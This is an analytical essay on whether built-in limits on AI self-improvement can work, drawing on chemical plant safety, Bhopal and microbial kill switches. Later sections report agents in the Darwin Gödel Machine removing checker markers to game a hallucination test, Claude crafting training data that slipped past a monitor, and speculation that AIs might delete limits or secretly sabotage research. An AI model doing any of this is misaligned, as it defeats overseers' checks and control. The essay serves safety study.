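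Waits can also be combined with other limits. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour a cap on research compute over a wait, but would ideally use both, since the cap slows research immediately and the wait has more effect in the long run.

### What a later decision can cancel

Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison fits because a control rod is an added safeguard that someone can pull out. In a TRIGA reactor the fuel would still end the surge, but nothing in the new model would slow the loop if Anthropic abandoned its wait. The finished weights are already on the company's computers, and an employee, a thief or an agent that got hold of them could use them the same day.

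annawang's version would make violations easier to detect. A company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. A law would also be harder to cancel than a company's promise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a well-enforced law is still a procedural safeguard, though, and annawang's proposal would let the auditor release a model early in an emergency.

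The delay to pretraining is also procedural, but it has one advantage over the wait. Until the company trains the model, nobody can steal or misuse it, so cancelling the delay would not produce a dangerous system overnight. This protection is a form of minimization that lasts only until training ends.

Among the technical proposals, the quantilizer is easy to undo, because q is a number in a program and anyone who can edit the program can lower it. A system like the one Steunebrink and colleagues proposed comes closer to an inherent limit. If it could learn only by adding small pieces, its owner would have to build a different system to allow large leaps. But the design would not guarantee a slow pace, because the owner could still run the system on faster chips and shorten the tests.

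## Can simplification make a limit easy to check?

People can rely on a limit only if they can tell whether it works. This is hard to tell for an AI system with billions of weights and a scaffold that agents keep rewriting. Simplification would mean making the system, or at least the part that limits it, simple enough for people to check.

### Why engineers count simplicity as safety

A simple system has fewer parts that can fail. If a shutdown system has ten parts that must all work, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole system works about 90% of the time. With a hundred such parts, it works about 37% of the time. Backup parts improve these odds, but someone has to inspect and repair them too.

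*Achieving World Class Performance in Oil and Gas Industry* (Nair, Schnebele and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers usually add a safeguard when a risk assessment finds a danger, and that this habit has "led to complexity and not necessarily safer plants". The paper describes two projects on which the oil company Chevron chose simpler designs. On one, its engineers removed redundant automatic shutdown devices, which reduced false shutdowns and the time spent testing equipment in hazardous areas. On the other, seabed pipelines had to withstand pressure surges, which engineers often control with an elaborate system of instruments. Chevron instead chose pipe with walls thick enough for the highest pressure it expected, which also saved money. These accounts come from the company's own staff, and they illustrate the reasoning but don't prove that simpler plants have fewer accidents.

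Simplicity also makes errors easier to find. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping a design as small and simple as possible, a principle they called economy of mechanism. They thought it mattered most for security. An ordinary bug produces a wrong result that somebody notices, but a flaw that lets intruders in can go unnoticed for years because ordinary users never try to get unauthorized access. To find it, someone has to read the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a university lecture on computer security, still covered their principles.

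A limit on self-improvement has the same weakness. Until a system pushes against the limit, a broken one and a working one look alike.

### Interpretable models as inherently safe design

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Varshney was apparently the first to apply inherently safe design directly to machine learning. His engineering example is an airship filled with something other than hydrogen. In machine learning, he was concerned about models that rely on accidental patterns in their training data. For example, a model might learn to diagnose a disease by recognising which hospital took the X-ray. It would do well in tests at that hospital and fail elsewhere.

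Varshney proposed using interpretable models, so that people can spot and remove such a pattern, and excluding any input with no causal connection to the outcome. A sequel, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), added that explaining an opaque model afterwards doesn't qualify as inherently safe design, because the explanation is "not the decision rule that is actually used". Both papers concede that interpretable models may score lower on standard tests of accuracy.

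This approach suits a model that approves loans from a few dozen facts about each applicant. A language model has no such list of inputs to prune, because it takes in text and learns which patterns to use. The hazard is also different. Interpretability would help people enforce a limit on self-improvement, but a model that people understood completely could still design its successor, and engineers who knew exactly why it made mistakes could probably improve it faster.

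Researchers have since developed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. By mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of weights. Features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work", and warns that the gap between what models can do and what people know about them may widen.

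The most complete explanations concern small models. For example, researchers have traced how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, chooses the name that completes a sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports a substantial gap between such results and an explanation of planning or deception in a frontier system. The best evidence comes from altering a network's internal activity and observing the effect. This takes a lot of resources, and less demanding methods are less exact. Researchers can also divide the same activity into features in more than one way, so the features they find don't determine which mechanism the network uses, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026).

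Most of this research explains a model after training, an approach Varshney and Alemzadeh ruled out. Some researchers instead train networks to be readable from the start. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) have five layers and were trained on simple children's stories. Their neurons specialise in features such as sentence patterns and the states of characters, but the models can't do abstract reasoning. The method may work for larger models, but nobody has yet used it to build a readable model that could do AI research.

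### A small gate around a large model

Even if the whole system can't be simple, one part of it might be. A developer could put a small, fixed program between the model and any change to it, and let a change take effect only if this gate accepts it. Under two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, every change has to pass through the gate, and the gate has to reject a change unless it finds a positive reason to accept it. A mistake in such a gate tends to block a good change, which somebody will notice. If the gate accepted changes by default, the same kind of mistake would let a bad change through and might stay hidden.

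*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working gate of this kind. It accepts a change only if independent checks confirm a gain in correctness, and the model proposing the change can't edit the gate's criteria. The gate is so small that its developers could check its five rules against all 72 possible inputs. They also built five deliberately broken versions, each violating one rule, and their checker caught every one.

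But this gate doesn't limit improvement. A small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70% while the gate was operating, which the rules allowed because they only require each gain to be real. To limit self-improvement, the gate would need a rule that also rejects real gains, such as those that lift the system's capability above a fixed level. The gate would then have to measure capability reliably.

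*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic gate can judge every change correctly. A candidate program could run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies, performing badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate would be wrong either way. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes such a program harder to write. The proof rules out a gate that accepts all real improvements and nothing else, but a gate can still avoid accepting any bad change, for example by rejecting everything.

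This is fairly good news for a developer who wants a limit. The developer can require a mathematical proof with every change and have the gate reject any change that lacks one. The gate will also reject infinitely many real improvements, but that is much less of a defect when the aim is restraint than when it is progress.

The impossibility proof also doesn't apply to gates that run a fixed set of tests with a time limit, as most real ones do, but scores on these tests can rise while the program loses abilities. Suppose a program can do ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can do has fallen from ten to five. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time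 limit, which would reveal the loss. A gate that caps capability would pass the original program as harmless, even though that program could do all ten tasks.

### Judging a change and proving it safe

A gate that judges changes by how they look must also be very restrictive to be reliable over many changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates how restrictive. Suppose the gate gives every change a safety score, and the scores of safe and dangerous changes form two overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. To let through only one in a million dangerous changes, the gate must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the dangerous average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only about 87 in a million safe changes would then pass. A gate that could prove half of the safe changes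 safe would accept 500,000 in a million, and no dangerous ones.

Scrivens's example of a proof uses the size of the change. Let m be the distance between the system's present behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and let L be the most that behaviour can shift for each unit of change in the weights. Any change smaller than

r = m / L

is then safe. Scrivens tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, using a method that trains 147,456 added numbers instead of the weights themselves. The gate accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, but L was only an estimate. With a proven value of L, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 numbers. Frontier models are far larger, and the method also requires someone to define where unsafe behaviour begins.

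### What a formal proof assumes

A formal proof consists of steps that each follow from stated rules, so a program can check it without understanding what it is about. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, base a general approach to AI safety on this difference. Their proposal has three components:

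- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

This approach applies economy of mechanism to AI by requiring people to understand only the proof-checking program, which can be as short as a few hundred lines. They don't need to understand the proof, and the AI itself can remain as opaque as any other neural network.

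The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the case where the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% after a thousand steps. If ε is one in 1,000, it is 37%.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof didn't cover a short circuit or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk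 that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

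Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to Dickson in the comments on his essay that engineers don't need to verify every possible system because they can design systems that are easy to verify. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. A proof that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database would have to cover that database and every other system the program might reach.

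Both points apply to a gate on self-improvement. Some useful rules concern only the developer's own software and hardware, where proofs work best, but those rules leave much of the hazard in place.

| Rule for the gate | What a proof would have to cover | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the weights without an approval code | The software and hardware that store the weights | Harmful changes that someone approves |
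| No training run above a set number of operations | The software and chips that count operations | Better algorithms |
| No change that lifts a test score above a set level | The program that runs the test | Abilities the test doesn't measure |
| No successor more capable than the present model | The successor's behaviour on every task | Little, but nobody can yet state the rule precisely |

### Cheaper proofs

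In that discussion, Omohundro repeated a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. They have since reached that level. The British research agency ARIA, which funds work on guaranteed safe AI, has changed its plans because of such progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for this work because he expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities. The agency moved £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

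Even when proofs take less work, they don't supply the specification. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to examine carefully. She also reports that early international agreement on using such gates has become less likely.

Easier proofs also have a drawback for a limit on self-improvement. A gate that requires a proof with every change is restrictive partly because proofs are hard to find. As AI systems get better at finding them, this difficulty will block fewer changes. Once proofs are easy to find, only the specification limits which changes pass. A system may also be unable to prove enough about its own successors.

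### Is the gate part of the system?

In engineering terms, a gate is an active safeguard, like the instruments that Chevron avoided on its seabed pipeline. Removing the gate would leave the model's weights and abilities unchanged, so it fails the CCPS test of being permanent and inseparable. A short program with a proof is still a much better safeguard than a complicated one, because people can find its errors before anything depends on it.

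Building the gate into hardware would make it harder to remove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time, or that people can slow down remotely. A chip might also be designed to run only weights that have a valid proof. An owner would then have to replace the chips to escape the limit, which takes far longer than deleting a program. But the same weights would run on ordinary chips, so the limit would apply only in data centres that use the special chips.

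A gate around one model, like a ban on self-modification, does not cover research on successor models. Covering it would require a gate on every computer able to train a competitive model, and the people who run those computers would have to keep the gates switched on.

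## Would a built-in limit survive an AI that changes itself?

If the owner of a chemical plant replaces a flammable solvent with water, the plant will use water until people change the process. A self-improving AI, however, may change any part of itself that it can reach, so a limit built into its original design may not survive once that design changes.

An AI that changes itself could remove a built-in limit that gets in its way, or weaken it by accident through many small changes. It could also keep its own limit but build a successor without one. None of this can happen to a TRIGA reactor, because its limit is built into its fuel and the reactor cannot replace that fuel itself.

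### Which limits a goal-directed system would keep

In 2008 Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, argued that a system pursuing a goal will usually protect that goal. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), he used a chess program as an example. Realistic systems have several goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, and can combine them in a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

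Suppose a chess program's utility is its chance of winning, and a separate rule confines it to one computer. The program predicts that it will win 60% of its games with the rule and 90% without it, so it will delete the rule if it can. It won't change its goal to checkers, because it evaluates that change by its present goal and predicts fewer wins at chess. Now suppose the utility function counts a win only if the program used one computer. Breaking the limit would reduce its utility to zero, so the program keeps the limit for the same reason that it keeps chess as its goal.

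This suggests writing the limit into the goals, but the wording has to be right. The chess program could obey its one-computer limit and still get advice from a different program on another machine. A goal that limits self-improvement would have to cover successors, helper programs and advice to human engineers. Developers also can't write a goal into a neural network as a formula. They train the network and hope it learns what they intended.

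Omohundro's argument also assumes that the system foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. A system that judged them by the goals it would have afterwards might replace a hard goal with an easy one. A system with poor foresight might make a change that accidentally removes both its goal and its limit. Today's models fit these assumptions only loosely, so the argument is a better guide to what a very capable planner would do than to what a current coding agent will do.

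*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. If so, a limit on self-improvement is the kind of obstacle a goal-directed system would remove.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Suppose a developer manages to build the limit into the system's goals, and the system changes itself only when it can prove the change is safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that such a system runs into an obstacle in mathematical logic. They studied agents that build successors like themselves. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes such an agent as "tiling itself".

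Let T be the axioms and rules with which the agent reasons. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check each of its actions in advance. It has to approve them all at once, by the following reasoning:

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
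2. The agent still has to show that these actions really are safe.
3. It therefore needs a proof, within T, that whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. T can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that T already proves. If T could do so for every statement, it would prove everything, including falsehoods.

To see why, suppose T proves that pressing a certain button is unsafe. Suppose T also proves that if T proves the button safe, then it is safe. T could then prove that it never proves the button safe. A system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, so T would in effect have proved that it is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

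The successor may be safe, but the agent can't prove it by the only method it accepts. It can still approve a successor that reasons with weaker axioms. Suppose T₁ adds to T₀ the assumption that T₀'s proofs are correct, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈. After ten successions, the latest successor has only T₀ and can't approve another.

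This would be an odd built-in limit, because it would cap the number of generations but not how much each one improves. It would bind only a system that continued to require proof.

Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. Benja Fallenstein replaced the fixed number of levels with an unknown number, so that every generation can use the same axioms and assume only that the levels have not run out. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system which assigns probabilities to statements can describe its own beliefs almost exactly, with an arbitrarily small error. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that gradually learns to trust its own later estimates. That trust develops over unlimited time, so it can't be used to certify any particular successor.

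A simpler option is for the agent to prove only that its successor contains an exact copy of the limiting rule. The agent then doesn't need to trust everything the successor proves. But no later generation could improve the rule's logic, so any flaws in the original would remain.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If an AI can't be sure what its successor will do, perhaps it will choose not to build one. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that a highly capable AI threatens people. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, to describe how a goal-seeking system would act.

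His example is an AI trained to make paper clips. It can copy the formula that rewarded it in training and use it to train a successor. If the formula rewards each AI only for its own clips, the two will compete for metal. Sharing a single formula doesn't solve the problem, because training can produce goals that differ from the formula. The first AI earned rewards by bending wire into clips and may have come to value bending. Its successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would then make more clips, but by the first AI's values it would be wasting metal. The first AI can't copy its actual goal into the successor either, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

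Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving itself and aligning a successor with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders and expects the abilities to arrive in the order listed here, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

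The companies' figures show no such plateau so far. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic uses Claude models to generate training data and write research code for later Claude models. This doesn't refute Salib, who is writing about AIs that pursue their own goals and decide for themselves. He accepts that people could push capabilities further without any AI's agreement, perhaps using narrow tools with no awareness of their goals. But a limit that works only when the AI decides whether to improve itself is of little use when a company directs its models' research.

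The argument is also weaker for changes that don't change an AI's goals. Editing a scaffold doesn't change the weights, where most of the goals presumably are. Salib grants that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, although he thinks running much faster might change an AI's priorities. Exact copies would share the original's goals, but Salib replies that those goals probably refer to the AI itself, such as "maximise the metal that I bend", which would make each copy a rival. That reply fails if the AI instead cares about the total bent by all copies.

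Salib's order of abilities may not hold either. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten significantly. Reducing faults that a benchmark can measure is much easier than making a successor share one's goals, but such progress would weaken Salib's brake. An AI that wrongly believed it had solved alignment would also go ahead with improving itself.

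An AI that changes itself might be unable to go back. In a forum exchange, Salib points out that a successor with different goals would not want to revert to the original. This gives AIs a good reason to be cautious, but caution by most of them might not be enough, because a single careless AI would become more capable while the others stayed as they were.

Even if AIs' refusal to improve themselves slowed AI progress, it might create another hazard. Salib suggests that AIs that wanted to prevent stronger systems could secretly sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code.

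### A system that rewrites its own scaffold

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present a working system that replaces the proof with a test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, made of a model whose weights stay fixed, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines its own test records, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, including weak ones, because some of these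 lead to better versions later.

A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly, so the improved agents seem to have been better than the original at improving agents.

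Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frozen model limits what the system can achieve. This limit lasts only until someone changes the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new model, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The evolved scaffold added about 40 points with the new model, compared with 30 with the old one, without further self-improvement.

In another run, the goal was to stop the model from reporting the results of tools it had never used. A hidden checker looked for this fault using markers that the agent's code produced. One version got a perfect score after only two modifications but still had the fault. The agent had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker could not detect the fault. Agents gamed the checker in this way more often when they could see its code.

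The frozen model and the fixed program survived every round because the agents had no way to edit them. The checker was also outside the agents' code, but it failed because it relied on something inside that code. A developer who wants a limit to last has to protect everything it depends on as well as the limit itself.

Zhang and colleagues left the program fixed to save computing power, not as a safety limit, and suggest letting future agents rewrite it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its tools while working on a task.

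### Limits learned in training

A developer could instead train a limit into the weights, for example by teaching a model to refuse to work on its successor. Further training might remove the refusal, much as it brings back knowledge after unlearning. AI systems now write some of the data used for such training.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether a model could corrupt another model through its training data. They told Claude to write data that would misalign a small research model and get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

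If a monitor catches 99% of harmful datasets and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one harmful dataset past it. An agent that learns from its rejections will have an even better chance.

Claude was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can do this but not that it would unprompted. The monitor is one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. The experiment also targeted general misbehaviour, not a refusal to help with self-improvement. Still, there is no obvious reason a trained refusal would be harder to remove than the rest of a model's good behaviour.

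### Engineered microbes that should not escape

Engineered microbes are the closest thing in engineering to a product that changes itself, because they copy themselves and the copies vary. Biologists want to release some of them, for instance to clean up pollution, but they also want to be sure the microbes will die if they spread too far.

One method is a kill switch, often a gene for a poison that turns on when the microbe leaves its intended environment. The microbe can live without this gene, so if a random mutation breaks it, the cell survives where its relatives die and passes the broken switch to its descendants. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, explain that natural selection favors organisms that lose such safeguards. In a population large enough for use in a field, a switch that depends on one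 gene will almost certainly fail, according to *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria*.

Another method is to make the microbe depend on a nutrient that people supply. This is unreliable with an ordinary nutrient because, as *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* notes, the microbe may find the nutrient in its surroundings or pick up the genes for making it from another organism.

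In 2015, Mandell and colleagues at Harvard and Rovner and colleagues at Yale made the bacterium *E. coli* depend on artificial amino acids, protein building blocks that don't occur in nature. Harvard Medical School's *Biological safety lock for genetically modified organisms* calls these the first studies to use a synthetic nutrient for containment. The Harvard group used a computer to redesign the cores of proteins the cell can't live without, so that an unusually large artificial amino acid fills a space that no natural one fits properly. Without the artificial amino acid, the proteins don't work and the cell dies.

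*Genetic Code Expansion* describes the best of the Yale strains, which needs an artificial amino acid at important sites in three essential proteins. If mutations defeat each requirement in one cell in a million, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in about one cell in 10¹⁸. But a single mutation in a transfer RNA, a molecule that carries amino acids to a growing protein, could put a natural amino acid in all three places. The Yale group therefore also deleted some transfer RNA genes. It detected no escapees, which put the escape rate below about one in 10¹².

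The US National Institutes of Health recommends fewer than one escapee in 10⁸ cells, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch*. Later results are mixed. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* reports a strain of another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, that easily meets the standard. In *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes*, researchers made 18 essential genes depend on the drug theophylline, one gene per strain. Most of their measurements were at the detection limit, so the true escape rates may be lower than those below.

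| Containment | Escape rate | Escapees among 10¹³ cells |
|---|---|---|
| Added poison, with an antidote that needs an artificial amino acid | 1.4 in 10⁵ divisions | About 140 million |
| One essential gene that needs theophylline | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | Up to 18–290 million |
| US guideline | 10⁻⁸ | 100,000 |
| *B. subtilis* that needs an artificial amino acid | Below 3.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fewer than 3,700 |
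| *E. coli* with three essential proteins that need an artificial amino acid | Below about 10⁻¹² | Fewer than about 10 |

The first row comes from *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*. That strain also depends on an artificial amino acid, but only because its makers added a poison and made the antidote depend on the amino acid. A cell that loses the poison no longer needs the antidote or the amino acid, which probably explains why this strain escapes so often. The Yale strain needs the amino acid for proteins that keep it alive, so it can't simply discard the part that restrains it. In the engineers' terms, the poison is an add-on safeguard, while the Yale strain's dependence is close to inherent.

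Some cells can escape even when the escape rate is very low. A ten-litre tank can hold 10¹³ bacteria. At one escape in 10¹² cells, that population yields about ten escapees on average, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. With enough food, a single escapee that divided once an hour would have about a trillion descendants after 40 hours.

### Why an AI could escape more easily than a microbe

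An AI equivalent of the Yale strain would be unable to do anything useful without something it can't make for itself. A company might keep part of a model's weights on separate, guarded hardware, so that a stolen or runaway copy would not work. But a capable copy might train a replacement for the missing part, or get another model to do so.

Escaping a built-in limit is much harder for bacteria than for an AI that understands the limit, because mutations are random. If escape takes three particular changes and none of them helps alone, a cell has to acquire all three by luck, while the AI can plan them and make them together. The Yale strain is safe largely because a cell would have to try so many combinations of mutations. An informed designer may need only a few attempts to succeed where a trillion random ones would fail.

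*Computational design and engineering of an Escherichia coli strain* (Zomorrodi, Hemez and colleagues, 2022) describes bacteria engineered to make an artificial amino acid for themselves. The containment strains don't need this amino acid, and the work wasn't intended to help microbes escape. But a designer could free a contained strain by engineering it to make the amino acid it does need.

Blind selection can also act on AI. If a limit lowers an agent's test score, a procedure like the Darwin Gödel Machine's will tend to favour versions that have lost it, even if no agent set out to remove it. A limit that doesn't lower the score would be less likely to disappear this way. Developers could also score each version on whether it keeps the limit and discard any that fail, but agents could then learn to game that score too.

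Testing is also harder for AI. The Yale group could look for one failure among a trillion cells, whereas a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine produces 80 new agents. If none of the 80 escaped a limit, and each had the same independent chance of escaping, the developer could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 4%. A useful test would need many thousands of modifications. It should also tell some of the agents exactly how the limit works, because a limit that holds only against uninformed agents may fail once agents can read about it.

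## Where has inherently safer design failed in engineering?

Inherently safer design has a mixed record even in chemical plants, which can't redesign themselves. Some companies kept large stocks of a dangerous chemical when they could have kept smaller ones. Others reduced one hazard but increased another. Both happened with methyl isocyanate (MIC), a chemical used to make pesticides.

### Methyl isocyanate at Bhopal

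Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a toxic, flammable liquid that boils at 39 °C and gives off heat when it reacts with water, so plants keep it at or below 0 °C. It is an intermediate, a chemical that companies make only to turn into something else, in this case carbamate pesticides. A plant that used MIC as fast as it made it would have almost none to spill.

In 1984 Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary was storing a large amount of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at its plant in Bhopal, although it wasn't making any at the time. On the night of 2 December, water got into a storage tank and reacted with the MIC. The National Research Council describes several safeguards that were out of action or too weak. The company had moved the refrigeration that would have slowed the reaction to another part of the plant. A scrubber that should have neutralised some of the vapour was not running, and a flare tower that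 should have destroyed the rest was down for maintenance because of corroded pipes. The curtain of water sprays was too small for the leak. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped and killed about 3,800 people almost immediately. Estimates of how many more people fell ill, became disabled or died early range from 100,000 to 200,000.

Safety calculations often assume that safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards are each assumed to fail once in 10,000 times, they should all fail together only once in a trillion times. At Bhopal, however, the same poor management and maintenance had weakened all the safeguards. If a shared cause like this disabled all three safeguards in the example once in 1,000 times, they would fail together a billion times more often than calculated. Monitors on AI systems could fail together in the same way if they all ran on copies of one model.

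A smaller stock of methyl isocyanate (MIC) would have limited the Bhopal disaster, and DuPont soon showed that a plant could operate with much less. DuPont had been buying MIC from Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia. When new restrictions after Bhopal cut off those shipments, DuPont developed a process that makes MIC as a gas and uses it up almost immediately. Its plant in La Porte, Texas, stored no MIC and had only a few pounds in the process at any time.

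### The near miss at Institute

Until 1977, the Institute plant made the pesticide carbaryl, its first carbamate, without MIC. That process used phosgene, another poisonous gas. It was also highly corrosive and created a lot of waste, and new laws on air and water pollution put pressure on Union Carbide to replace it. In 1978 the company switched to a process that used MIC. The yield rose from 86% to 92% and pollution fell, but carbaryl became the plant's largest use of MIC. The National Research Council concludes from this that rules against one group of hazardous chemicals can increase people's exposure to others. Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining could push AI developers towards more reinforcement learning describes the same mechanism.

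At its peak, the plant stored up to 500 tons of MIC. By 2008 the maximum was about 100 tons, because production had fallen. The stock served as a buffer between the MIC unit, which worked best when it ran continuously, and the pesticide units, which stopped and started with the farming calendar. Over the years, the pesticide units' consumption varied between 2.5 and 50 tons a day. With a smaller stock, operators would have had to shut down and restart the units more often, and accidents are most likely at those times. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, which bought the plant in 1986, considered giving each of four pesticide lines its own small MIC unit. Each unit would have held less, but an accident could have started in four places instead of one. The company decided the complications outweighed the benefit.

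In August 2008 a pressure vessel exploded and killed two employees while operators were starting up one of the pesticide units. Debris hit a steel shield protecting a tank of 6.8 tons of MIC about 70 feet away, but the tank wasn't damaged. The US Chemical Safety Board found that if the vessel had flown toward the tank, it might have driven the shield into a vent pipe and released MIC. The National Research Council records that the board's chairman called the explosion "potentially a serious near miss".

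The German company Bayer, which owned the plant by then, announced that it would reduce the maximum stock by 80% and stop storing MIC above ground. Local residents sued in February 2011, and the next month Bayer abandoned MIC without having restarted production, saying that delays would make it miss the growing season.

Congress had paid for the independent study of alternatives that became the 2012 report. Bayer told the Council that there were 29 known ways of making MIC and that the company had examined four of them closely.

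| Process | Advantage | Problem at Institute |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Uses MIC as soon as it is made | Impure at start-up, and one pesticide would still need some storage |
| Cyanate | Easier to match to production in batches | Many small reactors that could leak, and more hazardous waste |
| Diphenylcarbonate | Needs no chlorine or phosgene | Creates phenol, also hazardous, and needs an ingredient that was hard to buy in the US |
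| Enichem | Could avoid phosgene | Creates phenol, and had run only at under 5% of the plant's scale |

None of the options was best in every respect. The process that Bayer kept put neighbours at greater risk from a large leak, but it produced much less of the wastewater that would have harmed local rivers and the people who depended on them.

The National Research Council also criticised how Bayer had made its decisions. Bayer said that inherently safer design was integral to its safety management, but its records did not show that it had applied the four strategies systematically. The documents the Council received were disjointed, and some were undated handwritten notes with no named author. The Council warned that unless a company builds these ideas into its formal reviews, they are unlikely to enter "corporate memory", and later staff may forget or ignore them.

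### Moving the risk elsewhere

Union Carbide was not unusual in exchanging pollution for MIC. In *Conflicts and decisions in the search for inherently safer process options*, the chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot (1995) pointed out that nearly every chemical process has several hazards, and that reducing one can increase another. The added risk may also fall on different people.

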